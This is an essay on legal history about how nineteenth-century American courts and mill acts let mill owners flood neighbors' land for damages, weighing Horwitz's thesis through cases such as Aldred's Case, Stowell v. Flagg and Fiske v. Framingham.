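# How nineteenth-century American courts reshaped property law to favor industrial development

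## Land, water and mills before 1800

Between about 1795 and 1913, American courts and legislatures changed what a landowner could stop a neighbor from doing. Mill owners gained the power to flood other people's land if they paid for the damage. Owners along rivers lost the right to receive the whole stream, and judges often let factories and railroads continue to make smoke and noise that affected people living nearby. Much of the change came through the common law, the law judges make by deciding cases, with each decision serving as precedent for later ones. The best-known account is the legal historian Morton Horwitz's *The Transformation of American Law, 1780–1860* (1977). According to *Horwitz: Law and Economic Interests*, a summary on Libertarianism.org, Horwitz argued that American property law began with "a static agrarian conception" hostile to development, and that judges then reworked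 it to benefit entrepreneurs at the expense of farmers, workers and consumers. This argument depends on what the law was at the start, which is harder to determine than it seems.

### Precedent and remedies

A deed gives the boundaries of a piece of land but does not list what the neighbors may do on theirs. An owner's protection against a neighbor's smoke or floodwater is whatever a court will do when the owner complains, so a court can change that protection without changing the deed.

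Suppose a farmer buys a riverside meadow in 1790, in a state where judges award money to any owner whose stream a neighbor has reduced. Thirty years later, in a case between two strangers, the state's highest court rules that an upstream owner may take a reasonable share of the water, and lower courts follow the ruling. The farmer can no longer win a suit that he would have won the year before. The upstream owner gains what the farmer loses, and nobody compensates the farmer. A constitutional promise of compensation for taken property is little help to him because, on the traditional theory, the judges only declared what the law had always been and so took nothing. According to a review of Horwitz's book in The New York Review of Books, eighteenth-century judges "were not supposed to 'make' law", while their successors increasingly treated it as a tool of public policy.

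The remedy a court grants matters as much as who wins. A court may issue an injunction, which orders the defendant to stop, or award damages, which are money for the harm. A dam might earn its builder $2,000 and ruin a meadow worth $300 to the farmer who mows it. If the farmer can get an injunction, the builder needs his consent, which the farmer can sell for between $300 and $2,000 or withhold because he likes his meadow. If he can get only damages, the builder can flood the land, pay the $300 a jury thinks it is worth, and keep the other $1,700. The farmer then loses both his veto and any share in the profit. A reasonable argument for removing the veto is that when a pond would cover the land of ten farmers, any one of them can hold out for most of the gain, and a mill worth building may never be built. But a jury can also set damages too low, and an owner without a veto can't refuse them.

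Older English law offered remedies of differing strength against a nuisance, which the legal historian Daniel Coquillette traced in *Mosses from an Old Manse* (1979). A medieval freeholder could bring the assize of nuisance, an action to remove the offending wall or dam, or, for a short time after the wrong, pull it down himself. By 1601 the judges had agreed that a plaintiff could instead use a newer form of suit, the action on the case. Well-advised plaintiffs chose it because it was simpler, quicker, and open to tenants as well as freeholders, but it gave only money. A plaintiff could sue again for as long as the harm went on, which put some pressure on a stubborn neighbor, but for an order to stop he had to go to a separate court, the court of equity or chancery.

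In 1800 a landowner could block a neighbor's harmful use of property, but chancery granted the necessary injunctions much less readily than the principle against such harm suggested. Its jurisdiction over nuisances was "undoubted" but "not very frequently exercised", the English barrister Robert Henley Eden wrote in *A Treatise on the Law of Injunctions* (1821), and it rested on damage that money could not repair. American courts could use the power to protect a mill as readily as a farm. The plaintiffs in the New York chancery case *Belknap v. Belknap* (1817) owned a gristmill and a sawmill on the outlet of a pond near Newburgh. The court was ready to grant a perpetual injunction against the men charged with draining a nearby swamp if they lowered the pond that fed the mills. In *Philips v. Stocket* (1806), a landowner asked the Tennessee Circuit Court to stop a mill that would flood his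 ground. The judge recited the principle that nobody may use his property to injure another, but observed that mills "are a public benefit" and that the damage was slight, and leaned toward leaving the parties to their other remedies.

### How a mill works, and why mills collide

So many of these cases concern mills because a mill's power depends on what happens on other people's land. The builder puts a dam across a stream, which raises the water behind it into a pond. A channel carries water from the pond to a wheel, the water's weight turns the wheel as it drops, and a second channel, the tailrace, returns the water to the stream below. Two quantities set the power: the volume of flow and the head, which is the height through which the water falls. In modern units,

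horsepower = 62.4 × flow × head ÷ 550

where flow is in cubic feet per second and head is in feet. A cubic foot of water weighs about 62.4 pounds, and one horsepower is the work of lifting 550 pounds one foot every second. With 20 cubic feet per second falling 10 feet, the sum is 62.4 × 20 × 10 ÷ 550, or about 22.7 horsepower, before the wheel's own friction and leakage take their part.

A second owner then builds a dam a little way downstream, and his pond raises the water at the foot of the first mill's wheel by two feet. The same 20 cubic feet arrive every second, but they fall only eight feet, so the power drops to about 18.2 horsepower. The upper miller has lost a fifth of his power without losing any water. His actual loss is probably larger, because the bottom of his wheel now has to push through standing water. If an owner upstream diverts a quarter of the flow onto his fields, the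 mill is left with about 17 horsepower, even with its full ten feet of head. The upstream owner may instead change only the timing of the flow, by shutting his gates overnight to fill a pond and releasing the water in the morning.

Mill dams affected farmers because the ponds behind them flooded farmland. In a valley that rises five feet to the mile, a ten-foot dam backs water up for about two miles, flooding the flat land beside the stream, often a hay meadow. Lawyers called this flooding "flowage".

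Many of these disputes set one miller against another, so a rule in favor of mills would not have settled them. *The Law of Water Privileges* (1829), a review essay in the *American Jurist*, gives the example of two neighbors who own land along a stream. Near their boundary is a single fall, enough for one mill. Under the common law only the upper owner could use it, since the lower owner would have to back water onto his neighbor's land to get any power.

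### "Use your own so as not to injure another's"

Lawyers in 1800 turned first to the Latin maxim *sic utere tuo ut alienum non laedas* ("use your own property so as not to injure another's"). Its standard authority was William Aldred's Case, which the English judge Sir Edward Coke printed in *Part Nine of the Reports*. Aldred had a house at Harleston in Norfolk. His neighbor Thomas Benton owned a small orchard beside it, where he stacked wood high enough to block Aldred's windows and door and then built a pigsty close to the hall and parlor. Aldred sued for nuisance, meaning an interference with the use or enjoyment of land, and a jury found for him on both the wood and the pigs. Benton's side then asked the King's Bench to set the verdict aside, arguing that pigs were necessary "for the sustenance of man" and that nobody should be so delicate that he could not bear the smell.

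In Aldred's Case (1610), the English judges rejected the argument that a business's usefulness excused the harm it did to a neighbor. According to Coke's report, a house should offer a place to live, pleasure, light and clean air, and the law gave an action for the loss of any of these except pleasure. An owner who lost a fine view to a new building therefore had no claim. But a lime kiln, though "good and profitable", was a nuisance if its smoke made a nearby house unlivable, and so was a glover's lime pit that fouled the watercourse serving someone's home. Coquillette reads the case as setting a two-stage test. The court first asked whether the harm affected something necessary to the enjoyment of the land. If it did, the court would not weigh that harm against the usefulness of the defendant's business.

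Nineteenth-century judges would later loosen that second stage, but William Blackstone, whose *Commentaries* served many American lawyers as their main textbook, kept it intact. A man who built a lead smelter so close to his neighbor that the fumes killed the neighbor's corn had committed a nuisance, even though smelting was lawful, and had to "find some other place to do that act", in the words Coquillette quotes. Blackstone wrote in 1768, in a passage quoted at the head of Probe International's *Without Obstruction, Diversion or Corruption*, that a man also committed a nuisance if he blocked or diverted water that "used to run to another's meadow or mill", or if he poisoned a stream with a dye-house. The rule covered mills as well as meadows, but water that "used to run" somewhere could mean water that flowed there naturally or water that somebody had long been using, and the two readings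 could favor different parties in a dispute.

The maxim did not forbid every harm. The thirteenth-century treatise known as Bracton gives the example of a man who builds a mill on his own land and draws customers from another miller. The other miller suffers a loss but no legal wrong, which lawyers called *damnum absque injuria*, or loss without legal injury. An English court complained in 1867 that the maxim was "no help to decision, as it cannot be applied till the decision is made". The criticism is fair, because the words alone do not show which injuries count. Coquillette answers that the critics had separated the maxim from Aldred's Case, where the list of necessities determined which harms counted and the maxim only barred the excuse that came afterward. This answer works for smoke and light but less well for a stream, where both parties may need the same water.

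### Whose water?

The common law of rivers started from the natural flow rule, which entitled each riparian owner (an owner of land along a stream) to receive the water undiminished and unaltered by the owners upstream. A competing idea gave the water to whoever had first put it to use. A third, prescription, gave a right to someone who had used the water openly for a long time, often twenty years. The owner of an old mill could usually claim both first use and prescription, but a first user claimed protection from the day he finished his dam.

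The New Jersey Supreme Court case *Merritt v. Parker* (1795) shows how tangled rights to land, water and mills were. Parker had a sawmill and a dam on a branch of Rancocas Creek, and had held the pond since at least 1780. Merritt owned land upstream. In about 1792 he cut a trench from Parker's pond across his own farm to a small rivulet, giving it enough water to run a new sawmill of his own. The rivulet crossed a neck of Parker's land before rejoining the creek below Parker's mill. Parker blocked it there, and Merritt sued after the water backed up and stopped his mill.

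Merritt's case was an appeal to efficiency, though nobody at the trial used the word. Witnesses swore that there was enough water for both mills. Merritt's lawyers said that the strip of Parker's land that took the extra flow was worthless, and that Parker had acted out of hatred for his neighbor.

Chief Justice Kinsey told the jury that none of this mattered. He began with the doctrine of natural flow, *aqua currit, et debet currere* (water runs and ought to run). Nobody could divert a stream without the consent of everyone who had an interest in it, and if someone did so and persisted, a jury would be right to award almost any sum the injured owner named. Damages at the owner's own price come close to an injunction. Kinsey then said that Merritt had no right to cut the trench, because Parker, by building the dam, had "appropriated" the water and "acquired a property in" it. Even if Merritt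 could take the water, he could not send the extra flow across Parker's land without permission, because it was "as illegal to force him to receive a benefit" as to injure him. Parker was entitled to dam the rivulet on his own ground, and the jury found for him.

The ruling is weaker evidence for Horwitz than it first appears, because Parker, who won, was a mill owner too. The court did refuse to consider the argument that a new enterprise did more good than harm, and it let Parker keep a useless strip of land as he liked. But Kinsey moved from natural flow to first appropriation, apparently without noticing that the two rules conflict. A dam alters the natural flow, so under a strict version of the first rule, the owners below Parker could have complained of his pond from the day he built it, and priority would not have given him any property in the water. Prescription cannot explain the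 result either, since Parker had held his pond for only about twelve years when Merritt dug. Kinsey was protecting Parker's investment. He said it would be unreasonable for a latecomer to profit from a dam built at another man's "considerable expense" without paying toward it.

*Merritt* is limited evidence because it was a charge to a jury at a county trial, and Kinsey himself warned that it was hard to state unobjectionable principles "upon a sudden." But a few sentences later he called the rule against diversion firmly settled.

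### How strict were the old rules?

Two Connecticut cases make it hard to believe in a uniform, strict natural flow rule. In *Perkins v. Dow* (Supreme Court of Connecticut, 1793), a farmer had used small dams and ditches to spread a stream over his meadow. Most of the water ran off southward and never returned to the channel that led to the plaintiff's land and mill. The jury sided with the farmer, but the judges disagreed and explained the law to the jurors, who then awarded the plaintiff £15. The judges' rule was less strict than natural flow. It let the farmer take water for his kitchen and cattle, and also to enrich his land, so long as he let the surplus return to its natural course, which he had not done.

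The report of that case also describes an earlier one, *Howard v. Mason*, from 1783. The plaintiff and his predecessors had run a gristmill on a stream for more than seventy years. Nearly a mile upstream, the defendant cut a ditch and spread most of one of the feeder streams over his land, where the ground soaked it up. The jury found for the miller, but the court threw out the verdict. It held that a landowner could reduce the stream to improve his soil if he did it "prudently" and did not keep back the surplus, and the miller's complaint had not shown that the defendant had done anything worse. The miller should have won under a strict natural flow rule, and also on the basis of his long use. The Connecticut judges instead applied something closer to the reasonable use rule, under which each riparian owner may alter the flow so far as is reasonable given the others' needs. They did so more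 than forty years before Joseph Story's opinion in *Tyler v. Wilkinson* (1827), which is usually treated as the landmark. Their decision favored a farmer over a mill, contrary to the view that flexible water rules served industry.

Anthony Scott and Georgina Coustalin found a similar lack of order in the longer history of water law. *The Evolution of Water Rights* (1995) follows English and American law from the Middle Ages and describes "twists and turns" between periods when rights came from owning the bank and periods when they came from using the water first. If they are right, the rules of 1795 were one stage in a long alternation, and a historian who measures later change from that date should explain that choice.

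Even Aldred's Case was less settled at first than it later became. Coquillette repeats the legal historian Theodore Plucknett's warning that Coke drew no clear line between what a case had decided and what he thought it should have decided. He also thinks the case narrowed the older law, since medieval courts had been willing to consider a wider range of harms. The limit to necessities came as London grew from nearly 100,000 people in 1554 to 200,000 in 1602. If he is right, the supposedly timeless rule was itself an adjustment to growth.

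Aldred's pleadings in Aldred's Case accused Benton of "maliciously intending" to deprive him of his house. Lawyers by then copied this phrase out of habit, and nuisance required no proof of malice or even carelessness. Coquillette notes that some American courts much later misread the precedent by taking the phrase literally, and began to require fault. That would have made it harder for people living next to a factory to win a nuisance suit, since even a carefully run factory can produce a lot of smoke.

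The American record is thin, which adds to the doubt. The first volume of American court reports, Ephraim Kirby's for Connecticut, came out only in 1789. Before that, judges and lawyers worked mostly from English books, and most colonial decisions about streams were never printed. A strict rule may have governed hundreds of unreported cases, but it seems just as possible that juries reached compromises, as Kinsey clearly wished Merritt and Parker had done. Coquillette still thinks the ban on weighing a nuisance's usefulness was close to unquestioned law in both countries until well into the nineteenth century, and the textbooks support him. The old nuisance rule was probably strict as a statement of principle, but the evidence for a single strict rule on water is much weaker.

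### The colonial mill acts

Long before independence, several colonial legislatures overrode whatever rules judges applied to mills by passing mill acts, statutes that let a mill owner flood others' land on payment of damages assessed under the act. The act with the longest influence was the one Massachusetts passed in the legislative year 1713–14, which most later courts date to 1714. According to its preamble, quoted in *The Law of Water Privileges*, people had gone to great cost to build mills "serviceable for the public good". In raising a head of water, they had sometimes flooded a "small quantity of lands or meadows" belonging to others, which had led to "several controversies and lawsuits". To prevent such suits, the act let the miller keep his pond and pay the landowner a yearly sum assessed by a jury.

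The act replaced the landowner's power to block a dam with a right to yearly payments. The landowner could no longer sue at common law or tear down the dam, as the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court confirmed in *Burnham v. Story* (1862). The court added that the act had covered mills already standing in 1714 as well as later ones. The miller could flood a meadow without asking first, and a jury would then set the compensation.

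The 1829 reviewer wanted these statutes repealed for any future mills but thought the first one had made sense. Land was cheap and much of it was forest. In some places nobody knew how far the water would reach or who owned the ground it covered. Settlers needed mills to grind their grain and saw boards for their houses, and towns encouraged builders with tax exemptions and sites on common land. A farmer who lost a corner of wet meadow gained a nearby gristmill, which made his other acres more valuable. This plausibly explains why landowners put up with the arrangement. But according to the preamble, landowners had been suing, so at least some of them did not consider the mill enough compensation.

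The preamble stated this neighborly purpose, but the working clauses were much broader. The Supreme Judicial Court of Maine's *Brown v. De Normandie* (1924), reviewing two centuries of these laws, noted that the act of 1714 used very general terms, with no protection for mills already on the same stream and no limit on which streams a miller could dam. The Maine judges thought the legislators had not expected mills to crowd each other. In *Commonwealth v. Stevens* (1830), a case about a dam that flooded a public highway, the Massachusetts court had similarly guessed that the early legislators had "public-spirited proprietors" in mind and probably foresaw no conflict. The legislature kept the broad power to flood when it passed a new version of the act in 1795.

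Maryland went further than allowing flooding and let a builder take the mill site itself. Under a statute of 1669, printed in the Maryland State Archives' *Proceedings and Acts of the General Assembly, April 1666-June 1676*, anyone who wanted to build a water mill on another person's land could buy a writ from the colony's chancery. The writ ordered the sheriff to assemble twelve men, who reported the damage a mill would do and the value of ten acres at the site. The owner could then build a mill himself. If he refused, the governor could lease the ten acres to the applicant for up to eighty years, with a right to cut timber, at the yearly rent the twelve men had found. The applicant had to post a bond of 50,000 pounds of tobacco, start building within a year and finish within another.

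The writ required jurors to set the rent by valuing the land as it stood "before any further improvement", in the text preserved by the Maryland State Archives. The owner of the best waterfall in the county would therefore collect only the rent of rough ground, and the builder would get all of the waterfall's value as a source of power. This is the same valuation as in the $300 meadow example, here written into the law.

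Some landowners no doubt objected. The Province of Maryland's *An Act for the Encouragement… to build Watermills* (1704) stated that good sites were in the hands of children, of people too poor to build and of others who were "willfully obstinate" in refusing to sell. It raised the allotment to twenty acres, ten on each bank, and set stricter terms for the miller. He could keep no more than a sixth of each bushel of corn he ground, or an eighth of each bushel of wheat. If he took more, he forfeited a thousand pounds of tobacco, half of which went to the informer. If he left a ruined mill unrepaired for two years, the landowner could take the site back. A surviving grant under this system, now in the Maryland State Archives, gave one Lionel Copley twenty acres, almost six of them "barrens" and stream bank, after a jury had reported that the mill would harm nobody.

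Virginia's *An Act for Encouragement of Building Water Mills*, in an abridgement of 1720, allowed a builder who owned one bank to take only one acre on the other, at a valuation, provided that it did not include houses or orchards. Millers had to grind for customers in turn and keep to the legal toll. A free miller who broke these rules paid a penalty, while a slave or imported servant running a mill received thirty lashes for the first offense. Connecticut gave millers no such help. Its statute, as quoted in *The Law of Water Privileges*, treated a dam that harmed a town or a private person as a common nuisance to be removed. A farmer's power to refuse a millpond in the eighteenth century therefore depended a good deal on his colony.

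Historians overlooked Delaware until John F. Hart studied its statutes from 1719 to 1859 in *Property Rights, Costs, and Welfare* (1998). Hart found the colony's mill acts "highly redistributive". The legislature repealed them in 1773, and Hart thinks it was worried about mill crowding rather than opposed to the taking of land as such. He also found that Delaware's water law came mostly from statutes and rested on prior rights, so the natural flow rule was never the main rule there. When households complained that merchant mills, which ground flour for sale, would not grind their grain, the legislature required the mills to do it, "even at great cost".

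Legislatures also required millers to let migrating fish past their dams. Dams kept salmon, shad and other fish from their spawning grounds, and in most places the common law gave the public no remedy when a mill dam on a small river did this. Hart (2004), in *Fish, Dams, and James Madison*, counted thirteen states that by 1800 had laws against blocking the fish on some or all of their rivers. In 1735 Rhode Island required openings in dams from late April to the start of June. Some laws prescribed a planked slope ten feet wide and four times as long as the dam was high. These rules applied to existing dams, even those the authorities had approved. They reduced the mills' power, in some cases so much that the mill was hardly worth running, and officials occasionally ordered a dam torn down. James Madison introduced Virginia's general fish-passage law four years before he drafted the clause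 of the Bill of Rights that forbids taking private property without compensation, and Hart infers that he saw no conflict between the two.

The colonial miller had privileges that the common law would not have given him, and in return he owed duties to the people around him. Maryland also gave privileges to ironworks, which sold to a far wider market than the next few farms. The builder of a forging mill could condemn as much as a hundred acres, five times the limit for a gristmill. Ironworks also competed with gristmills for water. According to the history published by Mount Clare, the Carroll family's estate in Baltimore, the Baltimore Iron Works probably left a gristmill on Gwynns Falls short of water. The mill's owner, Dr. Carroll, who was also a partner in the ironworks, complained to the other partners, but they refused to pay him.

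## Flooding land for factories under the mill acts, 1795–1860

When Massachusetts legislators rewrote the colony's mill law in 1795, they declared that "many doubts and disputes" should not discourage people from building mills. They kept the 1714 rule that a mill owner could flood a neighbor's land and pay for the damage year by year. The colonial law had developed around gristmills and sawmills, but by the 1820s a woolen company was relying on it, and other manufacturers followed. The legislature granted the power to flood, but judges decided how far it reached, and some applied it reluctantly.

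### How the act worked

The Massachusetts legislature's *An Act for the Support and Regulation of Mills* (cited by its legislative year, 1795, though some writers date it to 1796) let anyone who had built a water mill, or who built one later, raise the water as high as the mill needed, even if the pond flooded other people's land. The builder had to own the mill site or have its owner's consent, whereas a builder in colonial Maryland could take the site itself. But he did not need the consent of the people he flooded, and he did not have to pay them in advance. The act's procedure began only after the land was flooded.

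A landowner whose land was flooded could complain to the county's court of common pleas, which ordered the sheriff to assemble twelve jurors. The jurors estimated the yearly damage, decided how much flooding the mill needed, and set the part of the year when the mill owner had to keep the water off. In *Cogswell v. Essex Mill Corp.* (1827), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court treated all three decisions as compulsory. Because the corporation already had a right to keep its water up all year, a jury had no season to set, and the court reasoned that the act did not cover the case.

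The jury's power to set the season for flooding could matter more to a farmer than the damages. Meadow grass grows in spring and early summer, and farmers mow it soon after. If the jury kept the water off during those months, a winter pond might do the farmer very little harm.

The yearly payment set by the jury stood until either side filed a new complaint and got it raised or lowered. If the mill owner didn't pay, the landowner, his heirs or whoever had bought the land could sue for the money as a debt. The winner recovered full legal costs even when the sum was under four pounds, which made small claims worth bringing. A mill owner who refused to give security for the yearly payments lost the act's protection, and the landowner could then sue him as if the act did not exist.

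In exchange, as under the act of 1714, the landowner lost the right to keep suing or to pull the dam down. According to Colt, in *Brigham v. Wheeler* (1866), these threats had discouraged mills "to a great extent", because a builder was safe only if he had good title to all the land his pond might cover. The act therefore removed the veto that each owner in the valley had held in practice.

Other states with mill acts gave landowners more warning. In Virginia and Kentucky, according to *The Law of Water Privileges* (1829), a builder first went to court, where a jury appraised the land he wanted to use or flood. He could not flood a house or yard. Rhode Island also required a jury's report before the dam went up, until a 1798 revision let mill owners flood land first and pay afterward.

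### *Stowell v. Flagg*

The act did not plainly state whether the new procedure replaced the old lawsuits or gave landowners another option. Abel Stowell tested the point by bringing an ordinary common-law action for damages against Samuel Flagg, whose mill dam had flooded his land. A jury found for Stowell. Flagg then argued that the court could not enter judgment on the verdict, because Stowell's only remedy was a complaint under the act.

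In *Stowell v. Flagg* (1814), Chief Justice Parker conceded that the common law would have allowed Stowell to sue, under the maxim against injuring a neighbor. But such a suit depended on the defendant having done wrong, and the legislature had authorized what Flagg did.

Stowell's lawyers pointed to a clause that made the jury's verdict under the act a bar to any other suit for the same damage, which suggested that other suits were possible until there was a verdict. Parker answered that only the landowner could start the proceedings, so a quarrelsome neighbor could put them off forever and keep suing at common law, which was the trouble the legislators had meant to end. The lawyers also argued that the act covered only future damage, so without a lawsuit landowners would get nothing for past damage. Parker replied that the jurors assessed harm already done, and that their figure then applied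 to later years as well.

Parker's best argument came from the clause on security, under which a mill owner who refused to guarantee payment would lose the act's benefits. If any landowner could ignore the act and sue, the mill owner would have had no benefit to lose. In ruling that Stowell could recover nothing, Parker also said that in the counties where landowners used the procedure most, the common-law suit had already "gone entirely out of use".

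Parker was less convincing on whether a legislature could take away a remedy at all. He compared the act to a law changing the form of suit for assault and battery. The 1829 essayist replied that a legislature might change how the victim sues but could not license the beating beforehand, and the mill act licensed flooding that might go on forever. Parker's own opinion supports this criticism, because he wrote elsewhere in it that the legislature had meant "to establish a right in the party causing the injury", which goes well beyond changing procedure. The case did not settle whether the state constitution allowed such a right.

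Parker remarked that the statute seemed to have been "incautiously copied" from the colonial acts, which legislators passed when mills were scarce and farmland was worth much less by comparison. He added, "But with this we have nothing to do."

The case therefore fits poorly with Horwitz's argument about judges. The economist Jenny Wahl points out in *Twice-Told Tales* (2002) that Horwitz criticized Parker for accepting the act while also reporting that Parker disliked it. Parker did have some choice. He admitted that the act was poorly drafted, and a judge hostile to mills could have preserved the common-law suit. But the clause on security makes Parker's reading the better one, so the decision to favor mills was mostly the legislature's.

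### From gristmills to woolen mills

The act's operative clauses, like those of its colonial model, covered "any water Mill", whether or not it served the neighborhood. A factory that made cloth for distant buyers could therefore use the act as easily as a village gristmill could.

In *Wolcott Woollen Manufacturing Co. v. Upham* (1827), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court ruled that the mill acts covered a dam several miles upstream from the mill it served. The company had built this second dam to store water and release it when the mill needed more, and its case against Jacob Upham depended on whether the acts applied. The court observed that mills often needed two or more ponds, though seldom this far apart. It added that the reasons for encouraging mills might "have ceased", but "the favor of the legislature continues".

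A distant reservoir could also do a new kind of damage by flooding meadows below its dam whenever the company opened the gates. Upham's side objected that no jury could predict this damage a year ahead, because it depended on when the company wanted water. The court thought jurors could estimate it from the harm already done, forbid flooding in haymaking season, and correct the figure later. The 1829 essayist was not reassured. If a reservoir could stand several miles from its mill, he asked, why not twenty or fifty? Mills built in between would be flooded one day and have too little water to run the next.

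The legislature had encouraged this reading. It amended the act in 1797, 1799, 1814, 1824, 1825 and 1829. The 1824 amendment extended the procedure to land below a mill dam and changed how juries could assess damages. According to Putnam in *Monson & Brimfield Manufacturing Co. v. Fuller* (1834), jurors could now award money for losses beyond damage to the flooded ground, but could subtract any benefit the dam brought to the landowner. A farmer who lost $50 worth of hay but gained $20 from the dam might receive $30.

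Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw gave the fullest defense of the mill acts in *Fiske v. Framingham Manufacturing Co.* (1832). He admitted that they were "somewhat at variance" with the absolute control an owner was supposed to have over his land. But he thought the way streams flow made some conflict unavoidable. A man might own a good mill site with plenty of room for a pond and still be unable to use it without backing water onto the next farm, so the two owners could not both enjoy their full rights. Since the public also wanted the mill, Shaw concluded, the owner of the flooded land should give way and accept fair compensation.

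This argument is stronger for a village gristmill, which the flooded farmer could use himself, than for a manufacturing company. Shaw quoted the preamble of 1714 in support, but did not explain why the same argument justified flooding the land of a factory's neighbors.

### Limits

The company still lost in *Fiske*. It had let water out through a gate on an artificial canal, flooding Moses Fiske's meadow and damaging his hay. The trial judge threw out Fiske's common-law suit, ruling that he should have complained under the mill acts, but Shaw and his colleagues reinstated it. They held that the acts dealt with natural streams, where owners had to put up with one another, and did not let a company lead water through a cut to land it would never otherwise have reached.

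Shaw applied the same reasoning to an ironworks nineteen years later. The defendant in *Bates v. Weymouth Iron Co*. (1851) ran a gristmill, a forge and a nail factory from a pond on one river. To get more water, it dammed a nearby brook that joined the river farther down. It then used a raised trunk to carry water to the new reservoir from its rolling mill, higher up the river. The reservoir flooded land belonging to Josiah Bates. The brook itself contributed little water. When the company held it back for a week in an experiment one February, the water only just trickled over the top of the dam. Shaw ruled that the acts let a mill owner raise only the water of the stream his mill was on. He refused to extend a power that limited common-law rights, so Bates recovered damages in an ordinary suit.

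The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court also held in *Commonwealth v. Stevens* that the acts did not excuse flooding a public highway. In 1861 it ruled that landowners could still bring common-law suits against a mill owner who diverted or held back water. A mill owner who flooded land outside the season set by the jury also faced an ordinary suit. In *Burnham v. Story* the court did not decide what would happen if a mill owner signed an agreement fixing how far he could flood and then raised his dam.

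One limit on the acts protected other mills. In *Brigham v. Wheeler*, Elbridge Wheeler built a dam downstream from Francis Brigham's mill and backed water onto Brigham's wheels. Wheeler argued that Brigham could only file a complaint under the acts and accept the damages a jury awarded. Colt rejected the argument, partly because the statutes by then forbade a new dam that injured a mill already running. He added that Wheeler's rule would reduce the number of mills by letting the owner of a lower mill destroy an upper one after paying damages. He called this a "marked invasion of private right".

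A mill owner kept his old right to stop a dam that harmed him, while a farmer whose meadow was flooded had to accept compensation. This shows a preference for mills over farms, though not always for bigger businesses over smaller ones. In 1829, an essayist had worried that if two people raced to use the same waterfall, a turning lathe could shut out a large factory because it took less time to build. Once the law protected existing mills, the first small mill on a stream could block a much more valuable one that came later.

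### A forced loan?

To see how much the farmer lost, suppose his meadow would sell for $800 and earns him $48 a year in hay, a return of 6 percent. Flooding it would add $500 a year to the profit of a mill downstream, before the mill's owner pays him anything.

If the farmer can veto the flooding, he will accept no less than $48 a year, and the mill owner will pay no more than $500. That leaves $452 a year to divide. If they split it evenly, the farmer gets $48 + $226, or $274 a year. At 6 percent, a permanent income of that size is worth about $4,567, more than five times the price of the meadow. Under the act, the farmer gets $48, assuming the jury measures his loss correctly, and the mill owner keeps the whole $452.

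The farmer may also value the meadow for reasons a jury will not count. Perhaps he can't keep his cattle through the winter without its hay, and would not give up the meadow for less than $70 a year. If he could veto the flooding, he could insist on $70. Under the act he gets $48 and is $22 a year worse off.

According to Wahl, Horwitz argued that the act forced landowners to lend money to mill owners. The argument has some merit. If the mill had to buy the meadow, it would need $800 at once, and borrowing that sum at 6 percent would cost $48 a year in interest. Under the act, it pays the farmer the same $48 a year and never has to raise the $800. In effect, the farmer finances the purchase without his consent.

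The farmer's financing is cheap only if the mill would have paid more elsewhere. If a lender would have charged 6 percent, the mill saves nothing on interest. If a new and risky mill would have had to pay 10 percent, its interest would have been $80 a year, and the farmer is in effect charging $32 a year less than the market would. The clause on security removed some of the risk that would have justified the higher rate. The financing subsidy is therefore modest at most, and much smaller than the $226 a year that the farmer lost along with his veto.

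"Forced lease" may describe the arrangement better than "forced loan". Someone who lends $800 can eventually ask for it back, and the farmer could not. But he still owned the meadow, could ask for more if the damage grew, and could use the land again if the mill closed. The US Supreme Court, in a 1906 opinion published by FindLaw, read the Massachusetts decisions in much the same way. The dam owner gained no title to keep water on the upper land, and so paid only for the harm done "from time to time". The farmer could still fare badly when the mill closed. The 1829 essayist asked how an owner could get adequate damages for land ruined by years of flooding once the flooding, and with it the yearly payment, had stopped.

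Wahl defends the act as meant to streamline the payment of damages. She argues that it saved both landowners and mill owners legal bills and "virtually guaranteed payment". She compares it to workers' compensation, under which an injured worker gives up the chance of a large award in court for a smaller but surer one. The text of the act supports her on this point. A farmer who won a verdict could collect a fixed yearly sum, backed by security, and recover his costs, while at common law he would have had to prove his case again for each new injury. The act made the $48 easier to collect, but it also took away any chance of getting $274. The comparison with workers' compensation leaves out this loss, because an injured worker never had the option of selling the right to injure him beforehand.

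Another of her replies is weaker. She suggests that making the mill owner pay at the start for future damage would have looked more like a loan than yearly payment did. That would be true if the owner were prepaying for harm that might never happen, but the critics in 1829 wanted him to buy the land, and a buyer who pays when he takes possession is not making a loan.

According to Wahl, Horwitz also claimed that mill owners could destroy land worth far more than what they gained. She asks why they would, when they had to pay for the damage. Whether they would depends on how much the jury awards. Suppose flooding a meadow is worth $30 a year to the mill owner and costs the farmer $48. If the jury awards the farmer $48 a year, the mill owner will leave the meadow alone. If it awards $25, he will flood the meadow to gain $5, and he and the farmer together will be $18 a year poorer.

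Wahl concedes two weaknesses that Horwitz did not mention. A jury might ignore the time that passed between the flooding and the first payment. Since the jury based future payments on present damage, the mill owner also had a reason to flood more land afterward. The second problem is smaller than it looks because the farmer could seek higher payments, although he had to bring another complaint to do so.

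Whether the act subsidized mills therefore depends on how generous juries were. Wahl says that knowing the size of the awards, and how closely they matched real losses, would reveal far more about whether the act victimized landowners. The 1829 essay contains the best contemporary hints, but they conflict. Its author wrote that small farmers often felt oppressed by "annual pittances", and that juries valued land by its present use, not its potential. But he also argued that manufacturers would do better to buy the land outright, because the interest on the price would often be less than the yearly damages. In the example, juries would have to award more than $48 a year for that to be true. If he was right, mills were paying farmers more than the market rate, which is hard to reconcile with a subsidy. However, he was trying to win manufacturers over to his proposal, and he gave no figures.

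That proposal would have let the landowner make the mill buy the flooded land at a price set by a jury. The legislature had rejected it at least once by 1829. The law began to allow lump sums within the next two decades or so, since Shaw described the damages in 1851 as "annual or gross". The charge of a forced loan therefore fits the earlier decades best. A lump sum ended the loan, but the landowner still had no veto, since a jury set the price.

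The act did prevent holdouts. Suppose the pond has to cover eight such meadows to earn its $500. Full compensation for all eight comes to $384 a year, which leaves $116, so the mill is worth building. But if two of the farmers each insist on $120, the total rises to $528 and the mill isn't built. The act solved this problem by giving the whole $116 to the mill. Legislators could have solved it in other ways, for example by adding a fixed premium to every award, which would have given the farmers a share.

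### The Billerica dam

The longest fight over flooded meadows in Massachusetts took place on the Concord River, which flows north through nearly flat country to a fall at Billerica. According to the geologist Robert Thorson's *The Historical Consequences of Ignoring River Science* (2019), colonists settled there in 1635 because of thousands of acres of natural meadow, and the local farm economy still depended on the meadow two centuries later. The first low dam at Billerica dates from 1710. On a river that falls only two inches per mile, raising the water 33 inches at the dam backs it up about sixteen miles.

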